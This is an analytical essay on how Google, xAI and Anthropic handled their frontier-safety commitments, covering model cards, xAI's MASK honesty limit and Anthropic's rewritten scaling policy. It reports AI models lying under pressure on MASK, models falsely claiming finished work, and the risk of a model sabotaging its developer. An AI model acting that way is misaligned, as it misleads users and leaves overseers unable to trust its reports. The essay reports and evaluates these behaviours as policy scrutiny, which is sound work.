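Google promised reports on dangerous abilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon" in the 16 April version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Bankston suggested that Google had either not finished its tests or adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release.

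The missing results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, which the company reported in its updated card of 9 May. Google sets alert thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, to give itself time to prepare. In line with its framework, it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. But for the first month, people outside the company had no way of knowing that the model had reached the threshold.

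### The "experimental" explanation

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said that Google had already run safety tests. She also said that the company releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and publishes a card when the finished product launches.

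That policy would be sensible for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, but Google had just given this model to everyone. TechCrunch also pointed out that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model, had no card either. The label can't explain that gap, because Google had already made 2.0 Flash generally available.

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It has a case on timing, because the White House commitments set no deadline for reports and other companies were late too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, as long as Google took to publish its first card.

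Google has a weaker case on outside testing. At Seoul it promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess its models. A company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders were involved. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. In the update of 28 April, it mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

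In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever Google calls it. They asked the company to define deployment that way, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's testers and the dates of their tests.

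According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo checks during development, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. Google had taken five months to give the explanation it had promised at Seoul.

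Google's practice then improved. A new version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, commits the company to assessing the risks of each new frontier model for its "first external deployment", a phrase that would cover a public experiment. In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card dated the 18th.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the earlier model's tests

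Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model uses much more computing power on a question before it answers. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with the update, although Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for the previous generation's Deep Think.

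The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests, which showed that the update was safe to release.

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a model card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the new model as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update, so the spokesperson's first answer appears to have been wrong. For seven days, subscribers had been using a model that Google had not announced, while the company answered questions about its safety by pointing to tests of an older one.

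### Did the update require new tests?

Under the framework in force in February 2026, Google had to reassess a later version of a model if it showed "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Whether Deep Think met this condition depends on how much of its improvement came from the new model rather than from extra computing power. The ARC-AGI-2 scores separate the two fairly well. The score for the earlier Deep Think comes from *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

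| ARC-AGI-2 score | Standard mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Changing the model added 46 percentage points in standard mode and 39.5 in Deep Think. Turning on Deep Think added 14 points to the old model and 7.5 to the new one. Most of the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% therefore came from the change of model, which Google's first answer left out.

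A gain that large is a material increase in performance in any ordinary sense. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but the condition wasn't limited to them. Google wrote that it would look for such increases with general benchmarks, including tests of reasoning. Google itself reported in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that the new model "significantly outperforms" the old one on a range of benchmarks.

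Google's best defence in the text is a bracketed phrase in the same part of the framework, which allowed it to skip steps where "a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Google had already reasoned this way in May 2025, before anyone complained, when it argued in a model card that tests of the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the May version, except in hacking, where it repeated some tests. But the two versions performed about equally well on most benchmarks. In the same card, Google wrote that it runs tests on a regular schedule and also after "exceptional capability jumps".

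Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on other grounds. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get such results from existing models, so companies should measure what a model can do at a given level of spending. On that view, releasing Deep Think changed little. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz took the argument seriously but replied that it matters when those results become cheap and easy to get. Brown also assumed, as most people did that week, that Deep Think still ran on the old model.

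The condition was met, but Google may still have complied with it. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model reached the alert threshold for hacking, as its predecessor had, but stayed below every critical level. On a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04. Google did not give the dates of these tests. If it finished them before 12 February, it followed its framework and only published the results late, but if it finished them afterwards, it released the model without an assessment it had promised. An evaluation covering five areas of risk would be hard to start and finish in a week, which slightly favours the first possibility.

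The timing also fits a race. On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored in the mid-60s on ARC-AGI-2, well above anything Google had published. A week later Google was back in the lead. But competition explains the early release better than the missing report, since a company with finished results can publish a summary with little effort. Google may have withheld the report to protect commercial secrets, because an honest card for Deep Think would have revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro a week before its launch.

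### Google narrows the condition

Two months after the dispute, Google changed the rule. Under the 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a material increase in performance is no longer enough to require a full reassessment. Google must also believe that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

The earlier version used almost the same words to explain the rule, saying that Google would reassess improved models because an improvement might undermine the justification. Google narrowed its rule more openly than OpenAI, which had narrowed its misalignment rule in a similar way by reinterpreting the text rather than amending it. Still, the amendment gives Google more say in whether its own judgment needs checking.

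There is a reasonable case for the change. Models now improve every few weeks, and fully evaluating each version would use up testers' time on changes that pose no new danger. Google also added detail about how it compares versions, including short tests for dangerous abilities that it may run before deciding. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new text clearer about when and how the company reassesses its models. It also notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has no separate framework for legal compliance. Google's safety framework may therefore also serve as its legal document, which would give the company an extra reason to narrow wording that critics have just accused it of breaking.

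Outsiders cannot easily tell who could have stopped either release. In the May 2025 card, Google said its internal Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

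Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In June 2018 the company responded with a set of AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. According to Google DeepMind's list of versions, it published the second edition of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day.

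| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| Law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | "Appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback, to align with those same principles |
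| Other harms | Proceed only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Much the same test |

The old promise did not ban all military work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2018 that the company would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. But an outsider could have told whether Google broke the promise, because a contract to build a targeting system would plainly have done so. Under the new wording, the same contract might be acceptable if Google judged its oversight appropriate.

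Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

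Many officials and voters in democratic countries would agree with Hassabis and Manyika. If authoritarian governments are going to have AI weapons, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help defend it may be worse off. But the argument doesn't cover everything Google removed. The surveillance clause prohibited only surveillance that violated accepted norms, and a government guided by the values they cite, "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", should not need such surveillance.

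Google also stood to gain from the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so this contract alone is unlikely to have been the motive. But a good relationship with the Pentagon may be worth far more. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also dropped bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model.

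### Excuses or policy reasons?

Of Google's three reasons, "experimental" most resembles a neutralization. Doshi accepted the rule that a model should have a card but claimed an exception for this release. The exception depended on the release being limited, and it was not. Google applied the label on the day of release, so it did not invent the label for critics, but the earliest public record of anyone using it to explain the missing card comes from nine days later. An internal definition of an experimental release from before March 2025, with a cap on the number of users, would show that Google had a real policy and departed from it. If Google never had such a definition, it could have used the label to excuse any release.

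Google had already described and used its "existing evaluations apply" policy in 2025. In February 2026, the company applied it to a model that had changed far more than those it had covered before, and misidentified the model in doing so. The spokesperson may not have known about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dated test results would settle most of the matter. If managers had approved a full evaluation before the launch, they had no broken rule to excuse. Otherwise, the important evidence would be what they told one another at the time about why the old tests were enough.

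The argument for democratic leadership is harder to treat as a neutralization, because Google publicly abandoned the rule instead of claiming an exception to it. Hassabis and Manyika may no longer have believed in the old list, though some of their staff still did. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter objecting to the company's military contracts, partly because they believed the contracts went against the AI Principles. People often appeal to a larger cause to justify dropping a rule, but they also do so when arguing about defence policy in good faith.

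One way to judge whether Google's stated reason was sincere is to ask whether it rules anything out. If Google changed its principles so that democracies could lead, it could have kept the weapons ban for all other customers, and it had no need to change the clause on unlawful surveillance. The new principles don't distinguish between democracies and other governments, though Google's contracts or its internal rules for approving sales might. If those documents showed Google turning down military work for authoritarian governments, they would be good evidence that Hassabis and Manyika meant what they wrote.

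## xAI: a missed deadline and an exceeded honesty threshold

Google gave a reason each time it departed from its commitments, even when the reason was wrong. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has given far fewer reasons. In 2025 it finished its safety framework late, then twice released models that exceeded a limit the framework set, once with a short explanation and once with none.

### How late was the framework?

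The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the summit in France, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) has that date in its file name, so xAI apparently published a draft on the day of the deadline. The company planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May. The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August.

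| Deadline | Date | Delay until 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitment | 10 February 2025 | 191 days, just over six months |
| xAI's own promise | 10 May 2025 | 102 days, just over three months |

Gallagher mixes up the two dates when writing that the framework came six months after xAI's "self-imposed deadline". A second copy of the draft from xAI has 20 February in its file name, and counting from that date would shorten the second delay by ten days.

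Whether xAI missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether the draft counts as a framework. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development". xAI disclosed in a later version, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), that it had begun training Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast around September 2024, so the draft applied to none of them. The first model on xAI's list that the draft could have covered was Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025. Because the draft exempted the company's main releases for nine months, it barely served as a framework, and the Seoul deadline is better counted as missed.

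The August version dropped this exemption. In that respect it was stricter than the draft, despite its looser wording.

### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after its own deadline had passed and before the framework was ready. The model had no system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. It was the company's first model card, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch.

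The card contained results that outsiders would have wanted in July. Grok 4 scored 60% on a practical virology test on which human experts score about 22%, and xAI had added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. But the card describes the versions available in August, so it does not establish what protections Grok 4 had at launch. The AI Lab Watch critic noted that xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to the model only in late August.

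### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation where lying is to its advantage and record what it says. They then ask about the same matter in a separate conversation, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. For example, the model may have to write a press statement for a company that wants to hide a data leak. If it denies the leak in the statement but confirms it when asked neutrally, it has lied.

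The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The honesty score is 1 minus that rate, so evasive answers count as honest, as do all answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief.

In its August framework, xAI set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a criterion for deployment. A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Grok 4, then xAI's best model, had a rate of 43%, so it already met the limit on the day xAI published the framework.

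The AI Lab Watch critic argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that meeting the limit was little evidence of safety. xAI's own explanations of its scores partly support this. The company suggested that Grok Code Fast 1 lied more in part because it had been trained to answer any request without clear criminal intent, and that a later model lied less because it followed instructions better. If so, MASK partly measures which instructions a model obeys. That matters to users who might be misled, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model would escape its developers' control, which is the danger the limit was supposed to address.

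### Grok Code Fast 1 exceeds the limit

On 28 August 2025 xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, in a post that Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1* quotes. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit the company had published six days earlier. The announcement post said xAI had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so outsiders were using some version of it at about the time the limit came out.

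xAI wrote in the card that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher reports this as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI did not go that far. The card never mentions the limit, and argues only that a high score mattered little for this model.

Even that argument is weak. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher also argues that losing control is a greater risk with a model that takes actions than with one that only talks. A coding model edits files and runs commands, and a false report of what it has done could hide a serious mistake. xAI later began to test for this, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model claims to have finished work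 it never did.

The framework offered xAI a possible defence, which the company did not use. Its deployment section allowed that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. xAI could have named this exception and explained why the benefits of a fast coding model justified it. That would still have been a stretch, because the framework's example was a release to trusted parties working on cyber defence, whereas this model was free to users of several popular coding tools.

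### A second breach and a narrow pass

Three weeks later xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model that can answer with or without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47% of questions with reasoning and 63% without. The coding explanation did not apply to this model, and xAI offered no other. It advised developers who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning turned on.

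| Model | Date of card | MASK dishonesty rate | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
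| Grok 4.20, modified questions | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Yes |

The Grok 4 Fast card also contradicts the framework's statement that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive users. In the card, xAI reported that the instructions it had deployed with the model contained nothing explicit about deception. It had tried adding a few sentences on honesty, which cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. So xAI knew of an easy way to make the model lie less but released the model without using it, although those sentences alone would not have brought the rate without reasoning under the limit.

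Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate of 49%", but that figure is the dishonesty rate in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), so the honesty score is 51%. The model narrowly met the limit. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a similar set of questions could easily have put the model over the limit. xAI wrote in the card that honesty training had reduced lying, yet both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

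The framework's only other numerical limit required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The AI Lab Watch critic complained that xAI had not disclosed whether it met this limit. The Grok 4.1 card gives figures that are probably relevant. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. xAI had not specified whether the limit covered such attacks.

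### The limit disappears

xAI kept the MASK limit, word for word, when it rewrote its framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. Breaking it again could then have had legal consequences. The next model for which xAI reported a score was comfortably under it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27%, though on a modified set of questions and only for the version that works as a single agent.

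xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops the limit and has no other numerical limits. xAI now decides whether a model's risks are acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new version is firmer about procedure, requiring risk evaluations before public release, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit. xAI gave no reason for the change.

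Eight days later the company, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the launch to 8 July. The model card followed on 14 July. A revised version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result" and reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, reports a rate of 1.90%.

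Some of this large apparent improvement may come from a change in xAI's grading. xAI no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this, since a model that plays a liar on request has not necessarily deceived anyone. But MASK tests models by putting them in situations that push them to lie, so the change may also exclude much of what the test was built to catch. xAI did not publish results for either model under the old grading, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27% came from the models becoming more honest.

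xAI had therefore ignored the limit in 2025 and removed it in 2026. The removal is easier to defend than the breaches. Critics had already called the limit a poor measure of danger, and the latest published score was well below it, so it was not visibly holding up a launch. An open explanation would have made the defence much stronger.

### Did anyone at xAI accept the limit?

Neutralization theory assumes that people accept the rule they break. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), the criminologist Travis Hirschi argued instead that people differ in how strongly they believe they should obey rules, and that weak belief is enough to explain much rule-breaking. Robert Agnew's survey evidence fits both views, because excuses mattered most among young people who disapproved of violence.

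Companies can also adopt rules they do not intend to follow. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organizations adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep those procedures separate from their daily work. xAI faced such expectations because it had promised governments a framework at Seoul. The framework's limit required no changes when xAI adopted it, and there is no public record of xAI delaying or changing a release to meet it.

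Some evidence suggests that xAI took the limit seriously. It trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and published embarrassing scores. It also kept the limit in a document written for California's law, when a company that didn't take the limit seriously would have had good reason to drop it. However, xAI could have been open about the scores either because it had excused the breach to itself or because it had never cared about the limit.

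xAI's remark about coding resembles a denial of injury, and the company wrote it before the public announcement, early enough to have influenced the launch. But it addresses whether a high score is dangerous, not whether the limit allowed the release. It also seems to have made little difference. If the model's purpose was what made the August breach acceptable to xAI, the company should have hesitated over Grok 4 Fast, which had no such purpose. It released that model anyway.

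The normalization of deviance does not fit the timing, because standards slip gradually and xAI exceeded its limit by a wide margin within days of publishing it. xAI may have simply overlooked the framework when writing the model card, but it modeled its tests on those in the Grok 4 card, which cites the framework in its introduction.

A race could explain the 2025 releases even if xAI never rationalized them, but the evidence of competitive pressure is only general. xAI was trying to win users in a crowded market, and no particular rival launch stands out as a trigger. The case may be a bigger problem for the strict version of the fraud triangle, which requires a rationalization for every breach. Grok 4 Fast looks like a breach without one, but it would be a counterexample only if xAI's managers also had no private justification, and their public silence doesn't prove that.

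It may also be a mistake to treat xAI as a single actor. The safety staff who chose the limit and reported the scores may have taken it seriously, while the people who approved the releases never thought about it. Messages from August 2025 could distinguish these possibilities. If somebody pointed out that 71.9% was over the limit and a manager answered that it was only a coding model, that would be good evidence for neutralization theory. If nobody mentioned the limit at all, the theory would not apply, because there was nothing to neutralize.

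## Anthropic: the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026 and explained the decision at much greater length than xAI did when it dropped its honesty limit. The company published a post, its chief scientist gave an interview, and the employee who led the rewrite wrote a long essay. Their reasons overlap but are not identical.

### The promise and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

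Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that this sentence was "in big bold font on the second page".

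The 2023 policy had one narrow exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. The new version allowed the company to lower its safeguards, but only if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, which adopted its competitor clause six months later, Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

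Two other changes weakened the policy before 2026. Under version 2.0, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards, only more tests and preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Hubinger had cited a closely related promise, that Anthropic would have conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3, as proof that the policy would bind the company. Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025, when ASL-4 was still mostly undefined.

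### A footnote changed just before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

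Anthropic's main argument was about the risk itself, that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from stolen model weights. It added that for AI research, the danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that some staff took the standard to mean that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He thinks that was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its new limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

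The standard was therefore ambiguous inside the company, which may help Anthropic's defenders. But some staff had read it strictly, and Anthropic settled on the lenient reading days before the strict one would have counted against a launch. Anthropic had published another revision of the policy only six weeks earlier, and making the change then would have looked better.

### What version 3.0 removed

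Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several former promises moved into the second group. The table compares this version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Some of the old wording is taken from GovAI's quotations of it.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
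|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | No general commitment; Anthropic promises delay in two situations |
| Current security | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Security for more dangerous models | ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation for the industry |
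| AI research, lower threshold | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks | None |
| AI research, upper threshold | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |

RAND, a research institute, ranks the security of model weights on a scale that runs up to SL5. SL4 would protect against theft by state-level adversaries.

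The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but did not lower any safeguard already in use. The filters against weapons requests, the access controls and the ASL-3 security measures all stayed. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals did not match them, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may now be the first company to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends.

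Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will also delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. Karnofsky rates both the upsides and the downsides of these promises as "pretty low", partly because a company can rarely find out what safeguards its competitors have.

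### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to tell the public more. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but some have produced results. In February 2026, it aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

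Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. It assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, supports its assessment of misaligned models with eight claims. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

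Anthropic must get external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Karnofsky conceded that the threshold for requiring review should probably be lower. He said few suitable reviewers exist because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety groups and may become donors to those groups.

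Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
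| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; limits who sees the full Risk Report |

These revisions tighten the policy in some ways and loosen it in others. The weapons threshold used to require a model that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. In July the company also narrowed its promise to share the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The reasons it gave, secrecy and the company's growth, are plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

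### Why Anthropic said it changed the policy

In its official post, Anthropic blamed uncertain science, an unfavourable political climate and requirements that it could not meet alone.

Anthropic had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported produced ambiguous results. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

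Politicians had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some safeguards also looked out of reach for any single company. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

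In the policy, Anthropic made the collective-action argument that one careful company cannot keep the overall risk low and would only let careless companies take the lead. It conceded there that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, put more weight on competition. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also said the rapid advance of AI had made one-sided commitments unwise.

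Karnofsky gave a different account. He wrote that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that neither a new danger nor a recent disappointment with politics had prompted it. He had been pushing for it since February 2025. He had also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he said that a voluntary pause had never been one of the policies' main goals, which were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

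He thought the old policy had met the first goal when the target was achievable. Anthropic's researchers built strong filters against weapons requests largely because the policy demanded them, and making the filters work required coordinating dozens of small decisions across the company. Once ASL-3 was in place, that urgency disappeared. The ASL-4 goals were so difficult that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

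Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, although Anthropic's policy describes "a collective action problem". He believed some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the race game described earlier, a company that ignored the harm from accidents would get a payoff of 5 whether both companies kept the safeguard or both relaxed it, so it would have no reason to agree to mutual restraint. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic could not persuade such companies by example, and it would take a law to restrain them.

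### The pressure to find that models were safe

Anthropic's old policy had two upper thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

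Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have amounted to deciding to stop the company. Karnofsky wrote that stopping "could be extremely damaging" and would bring little visible benefit to the public, which created the "enormous amount of pressure" he described. Staff were under the same pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Karnofsky wished the company were not in that position.

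The argument is good, and it applies to any company that judges itself and bears the penalty for an unfavorable judgment. But it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the pause. Anthropic could have kept it and let outsiders, who would have felt less of the pressure, make the judgment. Karnofsky's difficulty in finding suitable reviewers is a partial answer to this objection.

Anthropic was already struggling with one such judgment. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0. The old rule was not delaying a launch. Crossing the threshold would have required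 a written argument about misalignment, and Anthropic had just published something close to one.

If Karnofsky was right about the pressure, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare thresholds crossed once doing so no longer meant a pause. On 10 November 2026, it declared one crossed in an amended filing for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that Anthropic had based its decision that it met the AI research threshold on what it expected from future models. Its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

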